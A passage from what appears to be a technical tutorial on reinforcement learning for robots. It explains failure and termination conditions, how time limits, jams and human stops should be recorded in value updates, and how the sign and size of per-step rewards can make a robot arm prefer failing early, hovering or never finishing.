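The joint-stop entry limits impact speed and allows gentle contact. Duburcq and colleagues considered forbidding contact altogether, but the robot would then have had to stay so far from its stops that it would have balanced worse.

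Robots that follow a recorded movement usually have shorter lists of failure conditions. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) ends an episode when the robot's tilt differs from the recording by about 47 degrees, when the pelvis is 25 cm out of position, or when the height of the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist is off by 25 cm. *TaskNPoint* (2026), which teaches a humanoid to hit tennis balls, uses a tilt limit of about 46 degrees and ends the episode if a tracked body part sinks 25 cm below its reference. It ignores sideways deviation because the robot may have to move sideways to reach the ball.

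The tilt limits in these two systems and in the work by Jeon and colleagues are within three degrees of each other, which may owe more to convention than to physics. HumanoidBench sets the limit at about 53 degrees on slopes and 84 degrees on stairs.

Tasks that involve objects also need tests on those objects. *SimGenHOI* (2025) ends an episode if points on the object are on average more than 50 cm from where they should be, or if an expected contact between body and object is missing for more than ten frames. The contact test would be a poor fit for the cube task, because the arm has to let go of the cube at the end, and if it drops the cube on the table earlier, it can pick it up again.

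### A force limit for the arm

The lowest of several limits should determine the arm's force limit. Suppose the cube cracks at 60 N and the gripper's force sensor is rated to 100 N. If people work within reach, safety standards set a further limit. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, incorporated ISO/TS 15066. ISO/TS 15066 gives separate limits for different parts of the body, and allows 140 N on a hand or finger trapped by the robot. It also limits pressure, and a sharp corner can exceed that limit at a much lower force. In this example, the cube is the weakest item, and a limit of 40 N leaves some margin.

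In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020), Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues used the same kind of rule to train an arm to fit pegs into holes. Because the task involves contact, they defined a collision as a force above a set maximum in any direction, and ended the episode when one occurred.

The arm learned to avoid collisions more efficiently when a safety violation incurred a penalty as well as ending the episode. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues compared eight controllers in simulation, with and without the penalty. It reduced the number of collisions during training for all eight, by between 1% and 53%.

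The invented arm makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, but a sharp knock may last only 20, so a program that reads the force once per decision will miss most such knocks. The program should instead test the highest force recorded since the previous decision.

### Leaving room to recover

A robot that always returns to the start after a stumble gets no practice at recovering from one. DeepMimic avoided this problem by training separate skills for getting up, which start from lying on the ground. Another solution is to delay the end of the episode. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) counts the consecutive steps on which a humanoid fails to follow its reference movement, and ends the episode only after 150 such steps (three seconds) during recovery, but after a single one at other times.

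*Stubborn* (2026) compares two ways of delaying the end of an episode for a humanoid that has to get up after falling. One ends the episode after 200 consecutive steps in violation. The other ends it at random, with a small probability at each step in violation. At a probability of 0.01, one of the values tested, a robot that stays in violation gets 100 steps on average and has a 13% chance of getting 200. By the end of training, both methods produced better recovery than training without the random endings. But at some points early in training, the robot with the fixed 200-step wait could not stand up in any trial.

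If the failure condition allows several seconds of deviation before ending an episode, the robot can also skip the hardest part of a movement and rejoin afterwards. MuscleMimic reports this problem and finds that tighter limits helped in fine-tuning a policy on a single fast movement.

For the arm, a delay suits motor torque but not contact force, since one hard press may already have cracked the cube. Suppose its motors can stand excess torque for two seconds. The failure test then becomes:

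```
after each step:
    crushed  = highest contact force since the last step is above 40 N
    lost     = cube has left the table
               or cube will slide off before it stops,
                  and the gripper cannot reach it in time
    strained = any motor has been above its sustained torque limit
               for 20 steps in a row

    failure = crushed or lost or strained
```

The state needs to include the number of steps each motor has spent above its limit, for the same reason that it includes the hold count used in the success test.

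### Aborting before the irreversible step

All these tests rely on thresholds that somebody has to write down. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) has the robot learn when to stop. The method trains two policies together, one to attempt the task and one to put everything back in its starting position. The reset policy comes with a learned estimate of its return. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this estimate is roughly the probability that a reset will work.

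Before the robot takes an action from the task policy, the program checks this estimate. If it is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. With a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and reached a higher final reward.

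The estimate is least reliable in states the robot has never visited, where a mistake is most likely. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several estimates from different random initializations. A cautious rule aborts if any estimate is too low, and a bold rule aborts only if all are. They expected the cautious rule to require fewer resets but reduce exploration.

An early abort protects the robot's ability to start again, but it does not necessarily prevent harm. The arm could crack the cube and still return it to its starting position. The reset estimate would not account for this risk unless the reset reward also checked the cube for damage.

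### Why the running robot still needs a safety stop

A terminal failure affects the policy only through training. It lowers the return from violations, so the trained policy should commit fewer of them, but it does not block any particular movement. If the arm exceeds its force limit in one attempt out of 1,000 and makes three attempts a minute, it will do so about once every five and a half hours. Duburcq and colleagues say that their termination conditions complement strict safety guarantees on the running robot but cannot replace them.

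Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues put a separate layer of checks between the policy and the motors. If the arm cannot reach a commanded position, or could reach it only by moving a joint too fast, the layer skips the command and the arm stays still for that step. If the contact force exceeds its limit, the layer stops the attempt. These limits are stricter than those of the arm's built-in emergency stop, which halts the whole session until a person restarts it.

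The force check can react only after contact, so it needs to run much faster than the policy. A gripper moving at 25 cm/s travels 2.5 cm in the 0.1 s between policy decisions, far enough to crush something. The check also needs a margin, because the force can keep rising until the arm comes to rest. If the training limit is 40 N and the cube cracks at 60 N, the designer might set the stop at 50 N and then measure the overshoot.

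## Telling the learner why an episode ended: terminal states, time limits and human stops

Besides the success and failure tests, the software needs to record why each episode ended, because the value update uses that reason to estimate how much reward would have followed.

### The cube at step 200

Suppose the arm has put the cube on its mark and backed away, but the attempt reaches step 200 when the cube has been in place for only eight of the ten steps that success requires. Keeping still for two more steps would earn the +1, so the state after step 200 is worth 0.99. Suppose also that the learner estimates this value correctly.

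If the step limit exists only to keep training moving, the designer should record the end of the episode as a truncation, which gives a target of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Recording it as a termination would give a target of zero, and recording it as a terminal failure with a penalty of 1 would give −1. In mjlab, a designer can mistakenly record a time limit as a termination by forgetting to set one flag.

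| How the software records step 200 | Target | Estimate after one update, starting from 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Termination without a penalty | 0 | 0.88 |
| Terminal failure with a penalty of 1 | −1 | 0.78 |

The last column again uses an $\alpha$ of 0.1. The estimate won't fall all the way to the wrong target, because the arm also reaches this state earlier in other episodes, and those updates are correct. If one visit in five happens at step 200, the estimate settles near 0.78 without a penalty and near 0.58 with one. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states.

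The size of the error also depends on the policy. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either wait in its starting state for a whole episode of $T$ steps or leave at once. If it waits, the episode times out on one in $T$ visits to that state, and if it leaves, on none. A learner that counts time-outs as terminations will therefore value the same state differently under the two policies.

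If the cube's tenth step in place is step 200, the episode succeeds and runs out of time at once. Success takes priority, so the target is only the +1 reward.

A program can label the truncation correctly and still use the wrong value. The simulator resets after step 200, so the next state in memory is the start of a new episode. *rl-triton* therefore requires the calling program to supply the value of the true last state separately. If the starting state is worth 0.39, as in the earlier example, a program that used its value instead would compute a target of 0.38 rather than 0.98. Training software also collects data in blocks of fixed length, and a block often fills up in the middle of an episode. The episode is still running, so the learner bootstraps from the next state.

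Methods that use actual returns have no estimate to replace the rewards cut off by a time limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another remedy, letting episodes run past their nominal limit until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. The arm can earn +1 at most once, so about 460 extra steps would bring the discounted value of any missing reward below 0.01, but they would more than triple the length of a failed attempt.

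### Experiments on time limits

The best-known evidence comes from simulations that Pardo and colleagues ran in 2017 using PPO, a popular learning algorithm. They compared standard code, which treated time-outs as terminations, with a version that bootstrapped from the last state. One test used Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. With bootstrapping, it trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The standard code did significantly worse.

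In a task similar to the arm's, a ball earns +1 for pushing a cube to a target, then has to push the cube to a new one. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. The version with bootstrapping reached far more targets per test. With the standard code, the learner assigned no value to anything after step 50, so it gained little by leaving the ball well placed for the next push.

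Pardo and colleagues also tested learning from stored experience in a maze-like grid with a limit of 200 steps. Learning deteriorated quickly as the memory grew if the agent did not bootstrap at the limit, but memory size made almost no difference if it did. They argue that a policy runs out of time in different places as it changes, so old records show endings in states where the current policy would continue.

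*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) repeated the comparison with a different algorithm, TD3, averaging ten runs for each simulated robot. Bootstrapping at the time limit helped most with Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the 1,000-step limit more readily than the others. For walking robots, the error therefore tends to grow as the robot improves, because a robot that no longer falls always reaches the time limit.

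The arm's episodes end on success, so the pattern should be different. Setting the value to zero at step 200 does little harm early in training, when the arm's estimates are close to zero anyway, or late in training, when the arm finishes long before the limit. The mistake probably does the most harm midway through training, when the arm often has the cube in its grip as time runs out.

These experiments are old, but the rule is now standard practice. Milosevic and colleagues apply it even in a system where constraint violations cut the reward without a reset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction "the most consequential implementation detail" in the field, though it cites Pardo and colleagues for this and adds no new experiment.

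### Why Gymnasium returns two flags

Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, originally returned a single flag called `done` for every kind of ending. An entry in a dictionary of extra information gave the cause, but many programs ignored it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that on 21 July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard algorithm, handled time limits correctly. Programs that get this wrong use `1 - done` in the value update where they need `1 - terminated`.

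The developers considered replacing `done` with a richer value that old programs could still read as true or false. They also considered returning a discount factor that would be zero at a termination. They rejected both options partly because old programs would have kept running with the same mistake. The new interface returns five values per step instead of four, so a program written for the old one stops with an error until someone fixes it.

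Two flags still don't separate success from failure, because both outcomes are terminations with a next value of zero and only the final reward differs. *AGILE*, a training workflow for humanoid robots (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), uses a three-way label instead. It keeps the estimated value at every ending, then adds 5 for a good one, subtracts 5 for a bad one and leaves a time-out unchanged. A fall is then worse than continuing, even if the robot expects negative rewards from then on. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an offset of 5 shifts the value by 500 at a discount factor of 0.99, which is as much as the robot would lose from a penalty of 5 at every step forever.

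The termination flag matters for shaping rewards too, because the last term of a potential-based reward differs between a termination and a truncation.

### When the deadline is part of the task

With a real deadline, such as the conveyor belt that moves on after 20 seconds, a target of zero at step 200 is correct, but the robot must observe the time left. Suppose the arm is carrying the cube and needs 20 more steps to succeed. The value of its state is about 0.83 with 100 steps left, but zero with 15 left. If the state doesn't include the time, the learner must assign both situations the same value and the same action.

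Pardo and colleagues use a game to show how much this can matter. The agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or jump, for a reward of +1. Jumping leads to a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time can't learn this, so its best policy is never to jump.

In a second example, a small grid, the best behaviour depends on whether the time limit is a real deadline or only a training limit. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner gives 20, each move subtracts 1, and an episode lasts three steps.

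| Treatment of the three-step limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Termination, with the time left in the state | Goes to the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise stays put |
| Truncation | Goes to the more valuable goal, however far away it is |
| Termination, without the time left | Goes to the nearest goal, even when there isn't enough time |

The first two behaviours are each right for a different task. The third is wrong for both.

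Observing the time can also lead to unwanted behaviour. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to dive forward just before the end to gain some distance. This makes sense if the world stops at step 300, but a real robot would hit the floor. The arm has a similar weakness. The cube must stay in place for ten steps, so if it is not yet there with nine steps left, the arm can no longer succeed. Only a penalty for failure would then give the arm a reason to be careful.

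Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper always reports a truncation, so if a task has a real deadline, the designer has to write it into the task's own termination test. The library also provides a wrapper that adds the current step to the observation, which is enough unless the limit varies, in which case the robot needs to observe the time remaining.

### Interruptions the robot can recover from

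Resetting a real robot takes time, and some robots do it themselves. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around an indoor track. When the car hits a wall, a fixed controller backs it away within a few seconds and the car drives on. Most earlier methods record the collision as a termination. Honda and colleagues instead treat the collision and recovery as one long step:

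$$\text{target} = r + \gamma^{L}\,V(s_{\text{after}})$$

Here $s_{\text{after}}$ is the state after recovery, and $L$ is the number of steps until the learned policy takes over again. Suppose the arm jams, and a fixed routine takes 30 steps to free it and return the arm and cube to a starting state worth 0.39. The target is then $0.99^{31}$ × 0.39, or about 0.28. Treating the jam as a termination would give zero. Treating it as a truncation and counting the whole recovery as one step would give 0.38, because that ignores the three seconds lost.

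Honda and colleagues call the gap between zero and the correct figure a "hidden collision penalty", because it makes collisions more costly than the written reward specifies. The gap grows as recovery gets faster, and it is a serious handicap for a car whose best line runs close to the walls. Their method learned to drive faster than conventional updates did, in simulation and on the real car. It does not suit a cracked cube, because no routine can restore one.

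### When a person presses stop

Two lines of research treat human stops in opposite ways.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) starts with a policy that can already do part of the task and improves it using emergency stops. Each stop earns −1 and every other step earns 0. The training also pulls the new policy toward the original one, because avoiding stops doesn't specify the task. In a simulated moon landing, for example, a supervisor stops the craft if it descends too fast near the ground, so a learner that only avoids stops can do so by never approaching the ground.

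To isolate the effect of the ending, Pronovost and colleagues removed the −1, so that the reward no longer depended on stops. Training should then have reproduced the original policy. But when they marked stops as terminal, the new policy still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. A stop cut off all later reward, and this loss outweighed the pull toward the original policy.

They therefore record a stop as a truncation. With $e$ equal to 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the target changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$. If a technician stops the arm in a state with a value of 0.85, the target is −0.16 with a truncation and −1 with a termination. The stop still counts against the action, by an amount the designer now controls.

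With this treatment, the moon lander succeeded in 99% of attempts, even when each stop came 64 steps late. This is encouraging because people take time to react. Unnecessary stops did more harm than missed ones. The success rate was still 98% when the supervisor missed 98% of the steps that called for a stop, but it fell to 78% when an unnecessary stop was likely in 98% of otherwise good attempts, partly because each unnecessary stop kept the learner from observing the rest of the attempt. The supervisors in all these experiments were programs, so tests with people are still needed.

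If stops are treated as truncations and the technician stops the arm every time the gripper closes on a cable, the learner gets no data on what would have followed. It has to estimate that state's value from similar states, such as gripping the cube, and the estimate could be far too high. The penalty for the stop then has to outweigh any overestimate.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, treat a stop as a real ending after which the robot earns nothing. Their model suits a passenger in a self-driving car who puts up with a few mistakes and then ends the ride. Each action has a hidden cost to the observer. If $C$ is the total cost so far and $b$ is the observer's tolerance, the probability of a stop at the next step is

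$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C-b)}}$$

With a tolerance of 6, the probability of a stop is about 0.2% per step for a faultless ride, 5% once the costs reach 3, and 50% once they reach 6. The learner estimates the costs from both the steps where a stop happens and the steps where it doesn't. It adds the running total to the state and multiplies future value by $1-p$, so it accounts for the risk of a stop before one happens. If the arm faces a 3% risk of a stop and the next state is worth 0.85, its target is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.85, or about 0.82.

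Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game. Five people watched recorded drives and marked where continual discomfort would make them stop the car, which produced 512 examples. A model trained on these examples then simulated the passenger. The method averaged 8.3, compared with 4.9 for a learner that ignored stops and 7.4 for one that received a fixed penalty at each stop. The gap between 8.3 and 7.4 is weak evidence that the method beats a fixed penalty, because each had only five runs and the scores varied widely. The discount seems to matter, since the score fell to 5.9 without it.

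Which of the two treatments fits depends on whether the person who can stop the robot will still be there after training. Pronovost and colleagues test their policies without the supervisor, so a stop is only a training signal and shouldn't change what the task is worth. A passenger will still be in the car after training, and a ride that ends early loses whatever would have followed. The arm's technician is closer to the first case if they leave once training is over.

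If a technician stops the robot to go to lunch, the episode is a truncation and carries no penalty. If the technician stops it because of an event that the designer can define, such as the gripper closing on a cable, it is better to add that event to the failure condition and record a terminal failure.

All of this depends on knowing why the person pressed the button, so the software should ask at the time. *MoE-DAgger* (2026), a method in which a real robot pauses for human corrections, logs controller faults, safety or operator stops, and the robot's own requests for help as separate causes. For the arm, the full set of records could look like this:

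| Cause of the ending or interruption | Flag | Next value in the update | Reset the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in place for ten steps | Termination | Zero | Yes |
| Cube crushed or lost, or motor strained for too long | Termination | Zero | Yes |
| 200-step limit used only for training | Truncation | Estimate for the true last state | Yes |
| Deadline that belongs to the task | Termination, with time left in the state | Zero | Yes |
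| Block of training data full | Neither | Estimate for the next state | No |
| Jam that a fixed routine clears | Neither | Estimate for the state after recovery, discounted by the time taken | No, the routine restores the scene |
| Stop unrelated to the arm's behaviour | Truncation | Estimate for the last state | Only if the arm can't resume |
| Corrective stop by a supervisor who leaves after training | Truncation, with a penalty | Estimate for the last state | Usually, by hand |
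| Stop by an observer who remains after training | Termination | Zero after the stop; before it, the estimate times the chance of no stop | Usually, by hand |

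## Setting per-step rewards so that ending early or never finishing does not pay

So far, the arm's only reward is +1 for success. Designers often add a reward at every step, such as a small penalty for each step, a penalty for motor effort or a bonus for staying near the goal. The robot's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, so the level of these rewards can change which behaviour is best.

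### How a constant changes the best behaviour

Adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward changes the return of an episode of $T$ steps by

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, this is about $45c$ for an episode of 60 steps and $100c$ for one that never ends. The table below shows how a small constant changes the arm's returns. An attempt that runs out of time counts as never finishing, because the learner bootstraps after a truncation.

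| Constant added to each step | Success on step 60 | Failure on step 1, no penalty | Never finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.02 | −2.00 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.02 | 1.46 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

The arm does best by failing at once if the per-step reward is −0.02, and by never finishing if it is +0.02. Success is the best of the three outcomes only if the per-step reward is between about −0.012 and +0.01. The upper limit arises because a bonus $B$ that ends the episode is worth the same as $B(1-\gamma)$ per step forever, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a bonus of 1 is worth only 0.01 per step.

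Multiplying every reward and penalty by the same positive number does not change whether the robot does better by ending early. Adding the same amount to every per-step reward can change it, because the reward after an ending is always zero, whatever the robot was receiving before. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its existence. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. More training would not change this behaviour, because the agent already knows its environment.

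### Crushing the cube and hovering over the mark

Suppose the designer wants the arm to be quick and gives it −1 at every step, with a penalty of 20 for crushing the cube. A success on the 60th step returns about −45, while crushing the cube on the first step returns −20. Any success that takes longer than about 2.2 seconds returns less than crushing the cube on the first step.

A penalty of 60 would make the 60-step success the better choice, but training could still go wrong. An untrained arm that almost never succeeds can expect a return of about −100 if it continues, so it learns to crush the cube and is then unlikely to discover how to succeed. The next section works out how large the penalty has to be in general.

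Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 0.9 for every step the arm holds the cube near the mark, plus a bonus of 10 for success, which ends the episode. Hovering forever yields a return of about 90, so the arm never lets go. To make finishing the better option, the designer would have to raise the bonus above 90 or cut the hovering reward below 0.1 per step.

### Survival bonuses for balancing robots

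In a balancing task with only one setting to learn, a designer can plot the result of every possible policy. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) does this for balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The controller multiplies the pendulum's angle from vertical by a number $\theta$ to get the motor torque. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. The average penalty is lowest at a $\theta$ of about −0.1, where the motor pushes the pendulum back towards vertical. It also dips at a $\theta$ near zero, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down.

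Ending the episode when the pendulum tipped by more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) removed the dip near zero. But it created a new one at $\theta = 0.5$, where the motor pushes the pendulum over, which stops the costs sooner. This is a false optimum, better than all similar settings but worse than the best one. An algorithm that improves its policy in small steps could get stuck there, and a designer who only checked that balancing was the best policy would have missed it.

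A bonus for every step before termination or a penalty at termination can remove the incentive to end early. A third remedy turns each cost $x$ into a reward $e^{-x}$, which is between 0 and 1. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest this as a good default because it leaves no bonus or penalty to tune, although it slowed optimization in their pendulum tests. It suits balancing, where longer episodes are better. In the cube task, a reward that is always positive would encourage hovering.

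The size of a survival bonus matters too. Reda and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each time step it stayed up, then excluded the bonus when scoring the policies. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the robot learned to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. They also found that robots get stuck standing still more easily when the policy sets target joint angles instead of torques, because one fixed set of angles is enough to stand.

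A rough calculation shows why a large bonus discourages walking. Suppose standing earns $b$ per step forever. Walking earns an extra $m$ per step but carries a probability $p$ of a fall, which ends the episode. Walking is then the better choice if

$$p < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{m}{b}$$

With $m = 1$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 1, walking earns more reward than standing still if the robot falls less than once in about 100 steps. With a bonus of 5, it must fall less than once in about 500 steps, which is hard for a robot that is just learning to walk.

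Designers of humanoid robots still use survival bonuses, sometimes very large ones. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains walking policies for the Atlas and Unitree G1 humanoids with a bonus of 30 per step, although following a command perfectly earns only 5 for speed and 5 for turning. The bonus is meant to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. If the command is to walk straight at 1 m/s, a robot that stands still earns the 5 for turning correctly and almost nothing for speed. By the formula above, and ignoring smaller penalties, walking earns more than standing still if the robot falls less than about once every 14 seconds. The robot probably meets that condition from the start, because this stage of training begins with a policy that already imitates human walking.

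Duburcq and colleagues note that the termination conditions for their exoskeleton make the policy cautious only if the total reward is always positive. Otherwise, the policy tends to learn to end episodes early.

### When the robot learns its reward from demonstrations

The sign of the reward has the same effect in the imitation-learning methods that Kostrikov and colleagues examined. In these methods, a classifier called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's and outputs $D$, the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, and another, $\log D$, is always negative.

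Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the reward's sign alone by using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 at every step. The positive form of the reward was then about 0.69 per step whatever the robot did. The one-legged Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because a constant positive reward acts as a survival bonus.

Positive per-step rewards fail when the robot has a task to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated arm 600 human demonstrations of reaching for a block or pushing one block next to another, but with positive rewards it completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate how strong the incentive to delay can be, assuming an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward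 for each expert action and nothing for any other. Just before the goal, the robot can forever alternate between a wrong move and a right one. This loop earns more discounted reward than finishing if the discount factor is above about 0.62, and about 50 times as much at 0.99.

The remedy of Kostrikov and colleagues, a learned reward for the terminal state, relies on a flag in the state that marks the episode as over. The discriminator scores the flagged state like any other. If the learned reward there is $r_{\text{end}}$, the return from the final step becomes

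$$r + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

instead of $r$ alone. The expert's episodes end at the goal, so the discriminator can learn to reward ending. With this change, the arm learned quickly from the human demonstrations. Estimating the extra term by bootstrapping was much more stable than calculating it with the formula.

This remedy has a weakness if an episode can also end in failure, because every ending gets the same learned reward. Jena and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds. In the four-door task, the agent has to open the red door, but opening any door ends the episode. In the lava task, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts.

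| Reward | Empty room, one ending | Four doors | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Learned reward for the terminal state | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, either sign | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The learned terminal reward's 26% is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. The comparison may understate how well the method works, because Jena and colleagues reimplemented it with a different learning algorithm.

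The reward that can take either sign did best here, but these grid worlds did not include a survival task. Kostrikov and colleagues found that this reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily identifies the robot's clumsy steps, so robots often learn to end the episode early. Separate flags for success and failure might keep the benefit of a learned terminal reward without confusing the two, but neither group tested this.

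### Minus one per step as a way to say "as soon as possible"

A reward of −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal is called a *minimum-time* reward. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so the best policy is the fastest one. With discounting, a success on step $T$ returns

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} = 99\,\gamma^{T-1} - 100 \quad\text{at } \gamma = 0.99$$

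With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a single +1 for success at step $T$ gives a return of $\gamma^{T-1}$, and a minimum-time reward of −1 on every step, including the last, gives $99\gamma^{T-1} - 100$. The same relationship holds for episodes that never finish, where the returns are 0 and −100 respectively. If success is the only possible ending, the two designs therefore rank all policies identically.

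*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the minimum-time reward with two designs in which episodes continue after success. In all three, a simulated two-joint arm had to move its fingertip to a target. The minimum-time version ended the episode when the fingertip reached the target at almost zero speed. The other two versions ran for 1,000 steps and gave a reward of +1 for each step on target. One of them also gave a penalty based on distance from the target for each step off target.

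The minimum-time policies learned more slowly and erratically. But after training, they reached a large target about three times as fast as the policies from the other designs, and a small target about twice as fast. They also stayed on target for longer, although they received no reward for staying. Part of the advantage may come from the speed condition, which the other designs lacked. Policies trained without it had trouble stopping at the target.

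Vasan and colleagues then used minimum-time rewards to train two real robot arms and two small wheeled robots from scratch, using camera images. All four learned to approach an object until it filled a set share of the image, such as 12% for one of the arms. Vasan and colleagues report training times of two to three hours, but the 160,000 steps they list for the slowest robot would take almost four and a half hours at its ten decisions a second. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than policies trained with a reward for approaching the target.

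The method depends on the untrained robot reaching the goal by chance. Until it does, every step earns −1 and the robot has no evidence that any action is better than another. Vasan and colleagues suggest that about ten chance successes in 20,000 steps are enough, and their four robots averaged between 11 and 19. One arm averaged about 13 chance successes when the time limit was three or six seconds, but only about 8 when it was 30 seconds, possibly because the arm spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions.

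The cube task would fall far short. At 200 steps per attempt, 20,000 steps allow 100 attempts, so the untrained arm would need to succeed in one attempt in ten. Even the random drops in the earlier example land within tolerance less than once in 100 attempts. The task would need easier starting positions, a looser tolerance early in training or shaping rewards. Vasan and colleagues tried tightening the tolerance during training on their two arms, but only as a single demonstration.

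Running out of time also does not let a robot escape the per-step penalty. After a time-out, the robot moves to a new starting position, but the goal stays the same and the episode continues. Each step of the reset carries the same penalty as any other step. In one example with a penalty of 1 per step, a robot times out three times, each after 100 steps, loses 20 for each reset and then succeeds in 25 steps, for a total reward of −385.

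None of these tasks could end in failure. If the cube task used the same reward and ended when the arm crushed the cube, the arm could avoid all the remaining penalties by crushing it. If the only reward is +1 for success, crushing the cube returns 0, which is no better than never finishing. A designer who wants to keep the −1 per step can give a failed attempt a penalty of 100, equal to the total penalty for never finishing.

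### The robot that waited and then lunged

Per-step penalties can also affect when a robot acts. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. They rewarded closeness to the target only during the last second, because penalizing distance at every step would push the robot to move as fast as possible, with needlessly aggressive motions. Throughout the episode, they also penalized motor torque, collisions and abrupt movements, and these penalties were larger when the robot walked.

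The robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then run at the target. The task reward came at the same time whether the robot left early or late, but discounting made later walking penalties count for less. At the cube arm's settings, a penalty that comes five seconds later counts about 40% less.

Rudin and colleagues added a small penalty for each step on which the robot was more than 0.5 m from the target and moving slower than 0.1 m/s. If the reward period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target just before the episode ended, which would make a real robot crash. A reward period of one full second forced it to stop in a stable position.

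With these changes, the simulated robot could cross gaps of up to 1.2 m with at least 95% success, compared with 0.65 m for a policy that received the closeness reward at every step. But training was less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail.

The cube arm would have the same incentive to wait if it received its +1 only at step 200 and was penalized for motor effort at each step. Giving the +1 as soon as the cube is in place encourages it to start early. The effort penalty must still be small. If it exceeds about 0.012 per step, the penalties in a 60-step success outweigh the reward, and the arm gets a higher return by staying still.

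### End on success, or pay for holding the goal

A designer who wants the arm to finish can end the episode with a bonus, or let it continue and reward every step on which the cube is in place. At 1 per step, placing the cube on the 60th step and leaving it there gives a discounted return of about 55. A single bonus of 100 that ends the episode on that step gives the same return, provided the cube would always stay where the arm puts it. If the arm might knock the cube away afterwards, only the continuing version reduces the return when it does.

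The table compares these designs with the two faulty ones. In the hovering case, the arm brings the cube near the mark on the 50th step.

| Design | Success on step 60 | Failure on step 1 | Never finishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, penalty of 20 for failure | −45 | −20 | −100 | Fail at once |
| 0.9 per step near the mark, bonus of 10 ends the episode | 11 | 0 | 55 | Hover |
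| Bonus of 100 ends the episode, nothing per step | 55 | 0 | 0 | Succeed |
| 1 per step while the cube is in place, episode continues | 55 | 0 | 0 | Succeed |

Rewarding every successful step works only if a successful step earns more than any other step. PickCube's fixed reward of 5 for each successful step fits this design. If the episode ended on the first successful step, the arm would receive the 5 only once, and it could earn twice as much by hovering for 100 steps at 0.1 per step.

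Continuing the episode after success suits tasks where the robot has to maintain the result, such as holding a cube in the air or staying upright. If the cube rests on a table, continuing mostly produces data about an idle arm. After a success on step 60 of a 200-step episode, that would be the remaining 140 steps. Ending on success loses little here because the success condition already requires the cube to stay in place for ten steps after the gripper lets go.

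The arm can therefore keep its original reward of +1 for a success that ends the episode and 0 for every other step. The size of the bonus doesn't matter while it is the only reward. But crushing the cube returns 0, the same as running out of time, so this reward gives an arm that is unlikely to succeed no incentive to avoid crushing it.

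## Setting the size of the penalty for terminal failure

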